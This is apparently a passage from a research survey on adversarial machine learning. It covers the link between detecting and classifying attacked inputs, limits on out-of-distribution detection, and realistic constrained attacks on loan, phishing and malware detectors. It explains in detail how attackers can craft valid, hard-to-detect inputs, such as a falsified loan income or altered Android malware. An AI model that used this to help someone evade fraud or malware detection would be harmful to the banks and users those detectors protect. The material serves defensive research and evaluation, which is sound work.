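The theorem states that a detector robust at distance ε can be turned into a classifier robust at distance ε/2, on at least the same share of inputs. The classifier works as follows on an input x̂ that somebody may have altered:

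1. Run the detector. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it flags x̂, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector does not flag, and use the label of that input.
3. If there is no such input, guess.

Suppose that the detector is robust on x and the attacker has moved x by at most ε/2. If the detector labels x̂, the label must be y, because x̂ is within ε of x. If it flags x̂, the search always finds something, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector does not flag it. The search might find a different input x' first, but by the triangle inequality

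d(x, x') ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x') ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

so x' is also within ε of x. The detector did not flag x', so it must have labeled it y.

A simplified version of the loan example shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose the debt-to-income ratio is the only feature, and honest applicants have either a ratio of at most 0.32 and should be approved, or a ratio of at least 0.40 and should be refused. A detector that flags every ratio in between is robust at ε = 0.07, because a change that small cannot cross the gap of 0.08.

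Given a ratio of 0.35, the classifier searches ratios from 0.315 to 0.385. The only unflagged ratios it finds are between 0.315 and 0.32, so it approves the loan. The approval is right if the honest ratio was 0.32 but wrong if it was 0.40, because the classifier's guarantee only covers changes of up to 0.035, and this change is 0.05. The detector would have flagged the same record.

Error-correcting codes have the same property. Suppose a sender transmits every bit three times, so the only valid messages are 000 and 111. If two errors turn 000 into 110, the receiver can tell there was an error, but choosing the nearest valid message would wrongly give 111. The code can therefore detect two errors but correct only one. In general, a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. Ordinary inputs correspond to valid messages, and adversarial inputs to damaged ones.

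The classifier built from the detector is far too slow to use in practice. Its search is trivial with one feature, but nobody knows how to do it efficiently with a neural network and thousands of pixels. However, building the classifier takes no more training data than the detector did. Any proven minimum on the data needed for robust classification, regardless of computing power, therefore also applies to robust detection at twice the distance.

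Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a slow detector robust at ε. This detector flags an input if the classifier gives a different label to any other input within ε/2 of it. If an attacker changes an input x by at most ε to produce a mislabeled input x̂, the midpoint between them is within ε/2 of x, so the robust classifier gives it the right label. The midpoint is also within ε/2 of x̂, which has a wrong label, so the detector flags x̂.

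### Checking published claims

The theorem allows a plausibility check on any new detector. If a paper reports that a detector is robust at distance ε, it also implies a slow classifier that is equally robust at ε/2, and researchers have studied robust classifiers for much longer. Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors. Where a paper gave only separate error rates, he used the bound

robust accuracy ≥ 1 − (false positive rate + share of attacks missed + classification error)

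In 12 of the 14 cases, the implied classifier was far more robust than the best one known at the time. For example, Miller and colleagues' 2019 results for a CIFAR-10 detector imply 75% robust accuracy at an L2 distance of 2.9. A classifier built from that detector would have 75% robust accuracy at a distance of 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. The table gives this comparison for five detectors whose designs appeared earlier.

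| Detector | Data and budget | Implied robust accuracy | Best classifier at half the budget, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Extra class (Grosse and colleagues)** | MNIST, L∞ 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
| **Local intrinsic dimensionality** | MNIST, L2 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| **Kernel density and uncertainty** | CIFAR-10, L2 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| **Mahalanobis distance** | CIFAR-10, L∞ 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| **Feature squeezing** | ImageNet, L2 1.0 | 67% | 54% |

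The comparison makes it implausible that the detection rates reported in the 14 papers would hold against an informed attacker. It doesn't show that the original measurements were wrong, because most of the papers tested only fixed attacks, while Tramèr treats their results as estimates for the strongest possible attack.

The figures in the right-hand column are from 2022, so better classifiers would narrow the gaps. An improvement of a few percentage points would match the kernel density detector, but matching Miller and colleagues' detector would require raising robust accuracy from 30% to 75%. Closing a gap still would not show that the detector works, because Carlini and Wagner had already evaded the extra-class and kernel density detectors with informed attacks.

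Results from certified defenses, which come with a proof that no attack within the budget can succeed, independently support the factor of two. On CIFAR-10, the best certified detector had 37% robust accuracy at 8/255, and a certified classifier had 39% at 4/255. With both budgets doubled, the detector had 32% and the classifier had 33%.

Detection can still help within these limits. In *Two Heads are Better than One*, Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier on both the training data and the unlabeled test inputs, and let it flag inputs close to a class boundary. It reached 73.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 against an attack designed for it, compared with 51.6% without the option to flag. They applied Tramèr's check to this result, which stayed below the 79% that the best classifier had achieved at 4/255.

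They also showed that a standard attack can make a model look more robust than it is. On a simpler model that could flag inputs, AutoAttack left 59% robust accuracy, while an attack designed to avoid flags left 46%.

The check relies on the assumption that a slow classifier is about as hard to build as a fast one. Tramèr argues that the main obstacle to robust classification is data, not computing power, but he acknowledges that this is an open question. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) have since proved that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, a defense that computes more after seeing the input can be strictly stronger than any fixed model. The slow classifier in Tramèr's proof also does its extra computation after seeing the input.

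This weakens the assumption in general, but the separation concerns generative tasks, where a model produces content such as text. It doesn't show that more computation would help an image classifier. An earlier version of the same work, *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025), found that detecting attacks and neutralizing them are equivalent for classification but not for generative tasks.

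### Whether the theorem survives realistic constraints

Tramèr's proofs allow the attacker to move an input anywhere within the budget. He mentions one kind of attack that they don't cover, the adversarial patch, which changes pixels freely within a small connected area. Patch size does not satisfy the triangle inequality, because one slightly larger patch cannot cover two small patches in opposite corners of an image.

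Attackers who must produce valid inputs raise a similar problem. The following argument is an original extension of Tramèr's proofs, not a published result.

Suppose the attacker can submit only valid inputs, and the detector is robust against all valid inputs within ε. The classifier can then restrict its search to valid inputs. The search still succeeds because the original x is valid, and any input it finds is valid and within ε of x. The rest of the proof is unchanged, so a robust detector still yields a classifier robust at ε/2. The plausibility check also still works if the classifier used for comparison is subject to the same constraints.

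The converse can fail because the midpoint may not be a valid input. For example, a loan form might have a single field, "employed" or "unemployed", and the bank might approve employed applicants and refuse unemployed ones. If changing this field counts as a distance of 1, an attacker with a budget of 0.5 cannot change anything, so any accurate classifier is perfectly robust at that distance. With a budget of 1, an unemployed applicant can claim to be employed, and the form is then identical to an honest one. No detector can flag it without also flagging honest applicants, so there is no robust detector at twice the classifier's distance, as the converse would require.

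Constraints of this kind can thus make detection harder, compared with classification, than Tramèr's factor of two suggests.

One-way changes have the opposite effect. An attacker can often add code to a program but cannot remove the parts that make it work. Tramèr's first proof assumes that distance is symmetric, so that if the attacker can get from x to x̂, the search can get from x̂ back to x. Palumbo and colleagues state this condition explicitly in a related theorem. If the search can only add code, it may never reach x. A search that can also remove code may reach a program that the attacker could not have made from x, which the detector's guarantee does not cover.

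Even the first theorem can fail when changes can be made in only one direction. Suppose a model's only input is which of two functions, A and B, a program lists. Ordinary harmful programs list only A, and ordinary harmless ones list only B. Anyone can list an extra function without using it, but nobody can remove the one their program needs. A detector that flags every program listing both is robust against any number of additions, but no classifier is robust against even one, because a program that lists both could have started as either kind.

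This advantage exists only if attackers may alter both kinds of program. If they alter only harmful programs, the classifier can treat every flagged program as harmful. It then makes no more mistakes on ordinary programs than the detector does, and it is robust at the full distance ε without a slow search. The same holds for any two-class problem in which attackers have a reason to alter inputs from only one class, whatever constraints they face. In such cases, a detector's results can be compared directly with those of robust classifiers under the same constraints.

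### When out-of-distribution detection can be learned

OOD detection has limits of its own, even without an attacker. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when a learner that sees only ordinary data can learn to recognize data from elsewhere. An extended version, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, gives a formal definition. Detection is learnable for a set of possible situations, each with its own ordinary and OOD sources, if a single algorithm satisfies

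E[R(A(S)) − min_h R(h)] ≤ e(n), with e(n) → 0

in every one of them. Here S is a sample of n ordinary inputs, A(S) is the rule that the algorithm learns from it, R is the error on the mix of ordinary and OOD data, and min_h R(h) is the lowest error that any available rule h could achieve. The bound e(n) must be the same for every situation.

The first impossibility result applies when the in-distribution and OOD sources overlap, so that some inputs could come from either. For those inputs, the best decision depends on the likelihood ratio and on the share of inputs that are OOD, neither of which can be estimated from ordinary data.

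Fang and colleagues proved that even when the sources do not overlap, detection can be unlearnable with rules simple enough for ordinary supervised learning. For standard neural networks and sources that do not overlap, they found that detection is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, which allows far too many possible images for the condition to help much in practice.

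Fang and colleagues also give a more useful condition for a learner that faces only a finite number of ordinary distributions. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each ordinary distribution, a single rule is nearly optimal on both the ordinary data and every OOD source that might accompany it. This can hold when OOD images differ clearly from ordinary ones in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect a detector to work everywhere.

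*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) examines which assumptions make detection possible. It distinguishes uniform learnability, where the number of examples needed for a given accuracy is known in advance and is the same for all situations, from non-uniform learnability, where that number may depend on the situation and the learner can keep drawing examples until it has enough.

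Detection can fail even the looser standard when the ordinary and OOD sources never produce the same input. Suppose ordinary inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the OOD source always produces one number in that range that the ordinary source never produces. A learner cannot identify that number from any finite sample of ordinary inputs. If it accepts numbers it has not seen, it may accept the OOD one, and if it flags them, it may flag most ordinary inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri used rules that accept every number but one to disprove a conjecture by Fang and colleagues about when detection is learnable.

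They also proved that if α is the share of inputs that are OOD, no learner can keep its expected error below α(1 − α) in all such situations. With 10% OOD inputs, this bound is 9%, only slightly lower than the 10% error from accepting every input.

Further assumptions change the result, as the table shows. In every row, the ordinary and OOD sources do not overlap.

| Additional assumption | Non-uniformly learnable | Uniformly learnable |
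|---|---|---|
| **None** | No | No |
| **A gap of at least a known width between the sources** | Yes | Yes, if ordinary data lie in a region of known limited size |
| **A known limit on how abruptly the density of one source changes** | Yes | Yes, if ordinary data lie in a region of known limited size |
| **Ordinary data fill a convex region, one without dents or holes** | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
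| **A convex region, and ordinary data with a continuous distribution** | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions |

If the gap is wider than τ, the learner for the second row accepts every input within τ of a training example and flags the rest. It never accepts an OOD input, and it flags fewer ordinary inputs as the training set grows. This method resembles the distance-based detectors in common use. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that real data may often have such favorable properties, which would explain why OOD detection works better in practice than the impossibility results imply.

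An attacker who can move OOD inputs by ε can bring them that much closer to ordinary inputs, so the learner has to shrink its acceptance distance to τ − ε. If the attacker can also move ordinary inputs, the two kinds of input must be more than 2ε apart, as they must be for any robust OOD detector.

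## Which constraints a realistic attacker must respect

An applicant who changes the debt-to-income ratio to 0.35 but leaves the income at 4,000 and the debt payments at 1,600 submits an impossible record, because 1,600 divided by 4,000 is 0.40. A one-line check could reject it before the model runs. If the applicant instead reports an income of 4,600, the ratio is 0.348, which is also below the bank's limit of 0.36, and the three numbers are consistent.

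An attacker limited only by a perturbation budget would choose the impossible record because it requires a smaller change. Researchers who study "realistic" attacks often exclude such records, but they don't agree on what else to exclude.

### Seven separate constraints

*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 studies of attacks on tabular data (data in rows and columns, such as loan records). The list below largely follows its divisions. The web-page examples come from *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025).

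| Constraint | A loan application that breaks it | Another example |
|---|---|---|
| **Value types and ranges** | An income of −4,600 | A yes-or-no feature of a web page set to 0.5 |
| **Features that cannot change** | A different date of birth | A patient's blood group |
| **Relations between features** | A ratio that does not equal debt divided by income | A web page with 100% empty links and 20% links to other sites |
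| **The attacker's purpose** | A request for a loan too small to be of use | Malware that no longer runs, or a sentence with a new meaning |
| **Plausibility to a human checker** | A high salary for someone listed as unemployed | Program code that no person would write |
| **Cost** | A forged payslip that costs more than the loan is worth | A new web domain, bought to change a page's address |
| **Knowledge and access** | A change to a score that the bank computes internally | An attack that needs more queries than a service allows |

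Studies that call their attacks realistic often enforce only some of these constraints. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) checks value types, category codes and distance, but leaves relations between features to future work, so its method would accept the loan record with the overwritten ratio.

A small budget usually preserves the meaning of a picture, but may not do so for a table. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of changing "employed" to "unemployed" in a loan application. This changes only one feature, but if the bank then refuses the loan, the refusal may well be correct.

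Researchers who alter malware have to test whether it still works. *Tarallo* (2025) presents an attack on detectors that monitor program behavior. It describes running the original and altered malware five times in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. The behavior matched in 89% of cases. Some of the differences may have been random variation between runs, but a study that assumed the malware still worked could have overstated the attack's success.

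Cost also differs from distance. Ben-Tov and colleagues approximate cost by the number of changed features and the largest change relative to a feature's range. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe a method by Kireev and colleagues that uses real prices. It builds a graph in which each node is a possible record and each link is an allowed change with a cost, then searches for the lowest-cost path to a record that flips the model's decision.

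### The attacker's options as a set

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, write the allowed perturbations of a record x as

Δ(x) = {δ : ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε and x + δ ⊨ Ω}

where Ω is the list of rules and ⊨ means "satisfies". Their rules cover types, ranges, unchangeable features and relations. Adding purpose, plausibility and cost gives a fuller set of options:

A(x) = {x' : d(x, x') ≤ ε, x' ⊨ Ω, x' ∈ P(x), x' ∈ H, cost(x, x') ≤ B}

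Here d is the distance, P(x) contains the inputs that still serve the attacker's purpose, H contains those a human checker would accept, and B is the most the attacker will spend. Limits on the attacker's knowledge mostly leave the set of allowed inputs unchanged, but make it harder to find one that fools the model.

Suppose the applicant may change each amount by at most 15%. The income can then range from 3,400 to 4,600 and the debt from 1,360 to 1,840, and these two numbers determine the ratio. If the bank gets the debt figure from a credit agency, the applicant can change only the income, which must exceed 1,600 / 0.36, or about 4,444, for the loan to be approved. If a clerk also questions any income more than 10% above the 4,000 on last year's tax return, the highest income the applicant can report without being questioned is 4,400. The ratio is then 0.364, which is still too high, so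 no allowed change gets the loan approved.

*Phantomware* (2026) makes the same point about malware. A detector may recognize every working variant of a program, and then no search method can find one that evades it.

Adding a constraint can only remove options, so it never makes the best possible attack stronger. But a low measured success rate may just mean that the search was poor. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy ran two gradient attacks on a neural network for loan decisions, with the same constraints and budget. The older attack left the network's accuracy at 68.3%, the same as without an attack, while their new one cut it to 0.2%. The new attack had several improvements, including a step that recalculates any feature defined by a formula, such as a ratio, after each adjustment.

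### From features back to real objects

A loan record is already a list of numbers, but software must first compute numerical features from a program or a web page. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call the real objects the problem space and the numbers the feature space. A procedure φ computes the features x = φ(z) of an object z.

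An attacker who perturbs a feature vector x by δ still needs a real object z' whose features φ(z') equal x + δ. Such an object may not exist, and even if it does, it can be hard to find because φ usually cannot be inverted.

Suppose a detector records which functions an app calls, and the attack on the features adds one function and changes nothing else. Real code that calls this function also needs valid inputs and supporting components, which may switch on other features. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features, η, so the altered object actually has

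φ(z') = x + δ + η

The side effects can make the app look either more or less harmful, and the attacker usually can't calculate them exactly in advance.

Pierazzi and colleagues define four constraints on such attacks:

- **Available transformations** are the changes the attacker can make to the object, such as adding code but not removing any.
- **Preserved semantics** means that the altered object still does what the attacker needs. No procedure can decide in every case whether two programs behave alike, so the definition relies on a set of tests.
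- **Plausibility** means that the object looks genuine to a person who inspects it.
- **Robustness to preprocessing** means that the change survives ordinary processing, such as image compression or the removal of unused code.

They use these constraints to compare published attacks from different fields, including their own attack on Android malware detectors.

| Object | Transformations | Semantics | Plausibility | Preprocessing |
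|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Audio** | Added noise | Limit on the noise level | Resembles background noise | Survives MP3 compression |
| **Text** | Changed characters and words | Look-alike characters and similar words | Few edits, plus a user study | Not considered |
| **Harmful PDF** | Added or removed elements | Harmful network activity, checked in a sandbox | Opens in a PDF reader | Does not survive removal of irrelevant features |
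| **Harmful Android app** | Added code | The added code never runs | Mostly real code, and the app starts | Survives removal of unused code |

They also prove that an attack on real objects can exist only if an attack on the features succeeds under the corresponding feature rules. A successful attack on the features proves that a real one exists if the attacker can produce every feature change those rules allow, but not in general. This condition is roughly true of pixels but rarely of software.

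Some problem-space attacks, including the one on Android apps, are limited by the four constraints instead of a distance budget. Pierazzi and colleagues tested their attack on DREBIN, a malware detector, and on a hardened version that forces an attacker to change more features. The attack evaded both detectors with every app that their tool could modify without crashing. The altered apps had similar overall statistics, whichever detector the attack targeted.

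An earlier attack on Android malware could change at most 20 features, but evading the hardened detector takes 50 or more changes on average. Testing with that cap would have made the detector look much safer than it was.

Researchers still use these four criteria, for example in *REPLICANT* (2026), but they disagree about whether an attack must meet all of them. *DroidBreaker* (2026) argues against requiring robustness to preprocessing, on the grounds that no machine-learning malware detector yet includes the steps in question. It also argues that evading a detector is a different goal from looking innocent to an analyst. Which criteria an attack must meet should depend on the system under attack. If analysts see only the apps that the detector flags, an app that evades the detector never reaches them, so it doesn't need to look innocent.

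### Where the rules come from

Rules can come from people who know the domain. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) provides a small language for writing them down. A rule can compare features, combine them with arithmetic, restrict them to a list of values, or join other rules with "and" and "or". It can also refer to a feature's original value, for example to require that the new value is no lower.

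For a set of real loan data, they identified 94 limits on values, 19 unchangeable features and 10 relations. One relation gives the monthly installment I for a loan L with interest rate R and term T:

I = L × R(1 + R)^T / ((1 + R)^T − 1)

A loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has a monthly installment of about 332. An attacker who changes the term to 60 months must also lower the installment to about 222, or it will no longer match the loan's amount, rate and term.

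The software converts each rule into a penalty that is zero if the record obeys the rule and grows with the size of the violation. For the bank's ratio, the penalty is

|ratio − debt / income|

This is 0.05 for the record with the overwritten ratio and zero, apart from rounding, for the record with an income of 4,600. An attacker can then try to increase the model's error while keeping the total penalty low.

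Ordinary PGD fooled a neural network on 22.2% of the loan records, but none of the altered records satisfied the constraints. Using a solver to move PGD's results to nearby valid records didn't help, because the few valid records it found no longer fooled the model. In 97.5% of cases, a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates records and keeps the best ones, found a valid record that fooled the model.

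Constraints can also come from the data. CaFA, a system built by Ben-Tov and colleagues, searches the data for denial constraints, which are combinations of conditions that should never hold together for a pair of records. For example, if two applicants have the same income and the first has more debt, the first cannot have the lower debt-to-income ratio. The overwritten record would violate this constraint when compared with an honest applicant who has an income of 4,000, debt of 1,500 and a ratio of 0.375, because it has the same income, more debt and a lower ratio.

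CaFA first alters a record to fool the model while respecting feature types and ranges. It then uses a logic solver to adjust some of the features until the record also obeys the mined rules. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) still uses this method, and *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) offers another way to learn rules that nobody has written down.

### What incomplete rules do to an evaluation

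A test can count impossible records as successful attacks if a rule is missing, and it can exclude records that a real attacker could submit if a rule is too strict. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured both problems on a bank's marketing data. They checked how many real records passed the mined rules, then altered records so that each broke one of four hand-written rules and checked how many of these violations the mined rules caught.

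| Mined rules | Real records that pass | Planted violations caught |
|---|---|---|
| **100** | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| **5,000** | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| **3.5 million** | 14.4% | 100% |

CaFA's success rate was about 78% under a weak set of rules and about 30% under one of the better sets. The true rate may differ from both. Even the set of 5,000 rules missed a quarter of the planted violations, so some attacks counted as successes may have been impossible. The same set rejected 11.7% of real records, so it may have excluded attacks that would work.

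Ben-Tov and colleagues took 11 real phishing pages and tried to make by hand the changes that CaFA recommended. Up to about 55% of the pages then evaded the detector. But adding the mined rules gave no improvement over changing as few features as possible, because the rules missed subtle relations between the proportions of different kinds of links.

An evaluation also needs a way to score records that break a constraint. The benchmark TabularBench (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) assumes that a monitoring system quarantines them, so the attack counts as a failure and the model gets credit for a correct answer. This is reasonable if the real system makes the same checks. If it doesn't, an impossible record may reach the model and fool it, and the benchmark will have overstated the system's safety.

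Discarding impossible records can also make a model look robust when the attack was merely unsuitable. Silva and colleagues tested a network traffic classifier with an attack designed for images, which changed the classifier's answer on 81.8% of records. The attack did this partly by writing values as high as 247,739 into fields that should hold only 0 or 1. Their tool, AURORA, reduces an attack's score when the altered records differ too much from the originals, which lowered this attack's score from 81.8% to 0.12%.

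A constrained version of the same attack still changed 42.9% of the answers, and an attack designed for tabular data changed 89.2%. In the worst case, the classifier scored 73 out of 100 for robustness against the unconstrained attacks, but 13 against attacks that respected the constraints. An evaluation therefore needs both a rule that excludes invalid records and an attack that searches for valid ones.

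### Valid records and typical records

A valid record is one that could exist, even if it isn't typical of the data already collected. When writing rules based on data, it is easy to mistake what is typical for what is valid. One of the four hand-written rules for the bank data requires students to be single and no older than 35. Most students are, but 0.2% of the real records break the rule. Another rule requires an administrator's education level to be secondary. Every record in the data complies, but an administrator could have a university degree.

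TabularBench has a similar problem with its loan data, where each feature's limits are its minimum and maximum in the training set. A request for a larger loan than any in that set would count as invalid, although a real applicant could make it. CaFA also accepts rules even if up to 1% of the training data violates them. This makes it less sensitive to errors in the data, but the rules can exclude rare, honest customers.

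A bank applicant with an income of 160,000 and debt payments of 1,600 has a ratio of 0.01. This record obeys every rule, although a bank that serves ordinary salaried households may never have seen one like it. The record with an income of 4,000, debt payments of 1,600 and a ratio of 0.35 contains three ordinary numbers, but it cannot exist because the ratio would have to be 0.40. A rule check would catch only the impossible record, while a detector that looks for unusual values in each feature would catch only the rare one.

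## Why constraints can make an attack harder to detect

The applicant who reports an income of 4,600 submits a record that passes both a rule check and a check for unusual values. The applicant who overwrites the ratio leaves a contradiction that one line of code can find. Respecting the rules makes the falsified income harder to detect than the falsified ratio, and the same reasoning extends to attacks in general:

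1. A detector can flag an attack only if the attack leaves some trace in what the detector sees.
2. Unconstrained attacks leave many traces, because they break rules and disturb the usual correlations between features.
3. Constrained attacks leave fewer of these traces.
4. Detectors therefore have less to work with when the attacker respects the constraints.

This describes many of the attacks that researchers run well, but not all of them. How well it fits depends partly on where the traces come from. Grosse and colleagues expected every adversarial input to differ from ordinary data, but Carlini and Wagner, after evading ten detectors, concluded that the properties people had thought intrinsic to adversarial inputs are not. A trace therefore indicates a particular way of attacking, and another attack on the same model may not leave it.

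### Broken rules

Suppose a share q of attacked inputs breaks at least one rule of the domain. If the rules are correct and complete, no ordinary input breaks them, so a program that checks them flags exactly a share q of the attacks and raises no false alarms. An attacker who submits only valid inputs reduces q to zero, so the check detects none of the attacks.

Some systems already have such a check. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* describes industrial systems in which sensor and machine readings obey fixed physical relations during normal operation. Operators check these relations separately from the machine-learning model, so an attack that fools the model can still fail.

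The size of q depends on the attack. In *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) learned rules from records of network connections and of phishing websites. Their algorithm starts with every possible rule of a simple form and deletes each one that a real record breaks. Up to 82% of the records that PGD altered broke the remaining rules. After ten steps, the figure was nearly 60% for PGD but at most 10% for an attack that changes only the most influential feature at each step. Neither attack was constrained to obey the rules, so an attack can produce few violations just because it changes few features.

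Learned rules also raise false alarms. Those learned from the training records alone rejected 1.7% of clean test records in the network data and 0.45% in the phishing data. If 1% of inputs were attacks, a check that caught 82% of attacks and rejected 1.7% of clean inputs would have a precision of about 33%.

### A limit on every detector

Let P be the distribution of clean inputs and Q the distribution of attacked ones. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same set of inputs:

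TV(P, Q) = max over all sets A of |Q(A) − P(A)|

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same input.

A detector with a fixed threshold divides all possible inputs into those it flags and those it does not. If A is the flagged set, then Q(A) is the true positive rate and P(A) is the false positive rate. It follows that

TPR − FPR ≤ TV(P, Q)

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) uses this bound for telling machine-written text from human text, but it holds for any kind of data. A detector that compares the input's likelihoods under P and Q reaches the bound. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) derives a matching limit on the AUROC of 1/2 + TV − TV²/2, where TV is the total variation distance between P and Q. When TV is 0.1, even the best detector has an AUROC below 0.6.

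*On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022) explains that the distance equals the largest vertical gap between the best possible ROC curve and the diagonal that represents guessing. If a detector has a true positive rate of 90% at a false positive rate of 5%, the distance is therefore at least 0.85. A poor detector doesn't show that the distance is small, because a better one might exist.

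Broken rules fit into the same formula. If Q_v is the distribution of the attacked inputs that are valid, then

q ≤ TV(P, Q) ≤ q + (1 − q) × TV(P, Q_v)

The lower limit comes from flagging every invalid input. The upper limit adds the most a detector could gain by also examining the valid ones. Suppose 80% of an attack's results are invalid and the valid ones are at a distance of 0.3 from clean data. The best detector's true positive rate then exceeds its false positive rate by between 0.80 and 0.86. If the attacker submits only the valid results, the difference cannot exceed 0.30.

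The bound applies to whatever the detector sees at one time. Chakraborty and colleagues show that if a detector sees several independent inputs from the same source, the total variation distance between the two possible sources, measured over all the inputs together, approaches 1 exponentially fast as inputs are added. The exception is when the distance for a single input (TV) is exactly 0. The number of inputs needed for reliable detection grows roughly with 1/TV², so an attacker who reduces TV from 0.3 to 0.1 forces the defender to collect about nine times as many.

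### Attacks that leave the distribution unchanged

An attacker can sometimes change the data a great deal while keeping the distance between the clean and attacked distributions almost 0. In *Detecting adversarial attacks on random samples*, Smirnov (2024) considers a sample of n numbers from a standard normal distribution. The attacker sees the sample and must move it, as a point in n dimensions, by a distance R. The attacker does best by ignoring the detector and picking a random point that is R away from the original but equally far from the origin. The moved sample then follows the same normal distribution as the original, so knowing the strategy doesn't help a defender.

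This works unless the original sample lies within R/2 of the origin, where no suitable point exists. The gap between the true and false positive rates is therefore smaller than the probability that a sample lies that close to the origin. If each sample has 100 numbers and the attack typically changes each number by one standard deviation, that probability is less than one in a trillion.

Smirnov also analyzes an attacker who can only leave a number unchanged or move it up or down by a fixed amount. By his formula, such an attacker can alter about 99% of a large sample by one standard deviation and remain undetectable, about 63% by two standard deviations, or about 27% by three. The attacker has to see the data first, because changes chosen in advance are much easier to detect.

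Smirnov's attacker only has to change the numbers, whereas most attackers also need the change to do damage. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which avoiding detection limits the damage an attacker can do. A system starts in one of two states, with probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. An agent observes the state, chooses an action and earns an average reward of 1.

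An attacker who always shows the agent the wrong state reduces the average reward to 0. This also swaps the frequencies of the two observations, so the attacked observations are at a distance of 1/3 from the normal ones. A more careful attacker always misreports the rarer state but misreports the common one only half the time. The agent then sees each state exactly as often as normal, and no detector can find the attack from the observations. The average reward is now 1/6, so this attacker does a sixth less damage.

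### Disturbed correlations

Suppose the bank's applicants have an average income of 4,000 with a standard deviation of 1,000, and average debt payments of 1,600 with a standard deviation of 400. The two have a correlation of 0.9, because people with higher incomes usually take on more debt. An applicant who is average in both changes their income by a standard deviations and their debt by b. The squared Mahalanobis distance of the new record from the average is

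d² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation. The table gives the result for three changes.

| Change (a, b) | Income | Debt | Ratio | Length of change | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **(1, 1)** | 5,000 | 2,000 | 0.40 | 1.41 | 1.05 |
| **(1, −1)** | 5,000 | 1,200 | 0.24 | 1.41 | 20 |
| **(0, −0.41)** | 4,000 | 1,436 | 0.359 | 0.41 | 0.88 |

If income and debt follow a joint normal distribution, 95% of ordinary records have a d² below 5.99. Raising both values together keeps d² well below this cut-off. Raising one and lowering the other makes d² more than three times the cut-off, although the change is equally long. Checking each feature separately could not tell the two records apart, because every value is one standard deviation from its average.

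The same distance, d, also limits how well any detector can perform. If an attacker adds the same change to every record, the total variation distance between the distributions of clean and altered records is 2Φ(d/2) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 0.39 for the change (1, 1) and 0.97 for (1, −1). At a false positive rate of 5%, the best possible detector would catch 27% of the records with the first change and 99.8% of those with the second.

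A person can earn 5,000 and owe 1,200 a month, so the record with a d² of 20 breaks no rule. Constraints would stop it from being a statistical outlier only if they also required records to be typical, and most do not.

Following the correlation can also defeat the purpose of the attack. The applicant who raises both numbers still has a ratio of 0.40, and the bank still refuses the loan. In this example, the applicant can easily avoid the problem by leaving the income alone and lowering the debt by slightly more than 160. The bank then approves the loan, and the record is less conspicuous than either of the others. An applicant much further from the bank's limit would need a larger change and would have more trouble hiding it.

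### Two identical records

Two applicants each report an income of 4,600, debt payments of 1,600 and a ratio of 0.348. One really earns 4,600 and the other earns 4,000. A detector that sees only the record flags both or neither, however large the model or its training set. To tell them apart, the bank needs outside evidence, such as a payslip or a tax return.

When a record is equally common among honest and falsified applications, the probability that it is falsified equals the share of all applications that are falsified. Seeing the record therefore doesn't help the bank judge whether the application is falsified.

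A detector can still do well on average even if every falsified record matches an honest one. Suppose that all falsified records have a ratio between 0.34 and 0.36, just under the bank's limit, and that 5% of honest records do too. Flagging everything in this range catches every falsified record at a false positive rate of 5%. But if 1% of applications are falsified, only about 17% of the flagged records are falsified, and the honest applicant with a ratio of 0.348 is wrongly flagged. Attackers could also weaken this detector by spreading their ratios over a wider range.

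*Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2018) describes a similar limit for classifiers. Where classes overlap in the data, every model makes some errors, so an attacker can always find a few misclassified inputs without leaving the data manifold. These inputs lie near the boundary between classes. The paper proposes flagging inputs when the model is uncertain about them, which should catch such attacks but would also flag legitimate inputs near the boundary.

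### What constraints cost the attacker

A constraint can make an attack harder to detect when the attacker was not trying to hide, such as one who looks only for the smallest change that fools the model. It can't make the best possible attack harder to detect, because it only removes options. Researchers often test detectors against attackers who are not trying to hide, and a high detection rate may then come mostly from invalid records that a careful attacker would never submit.

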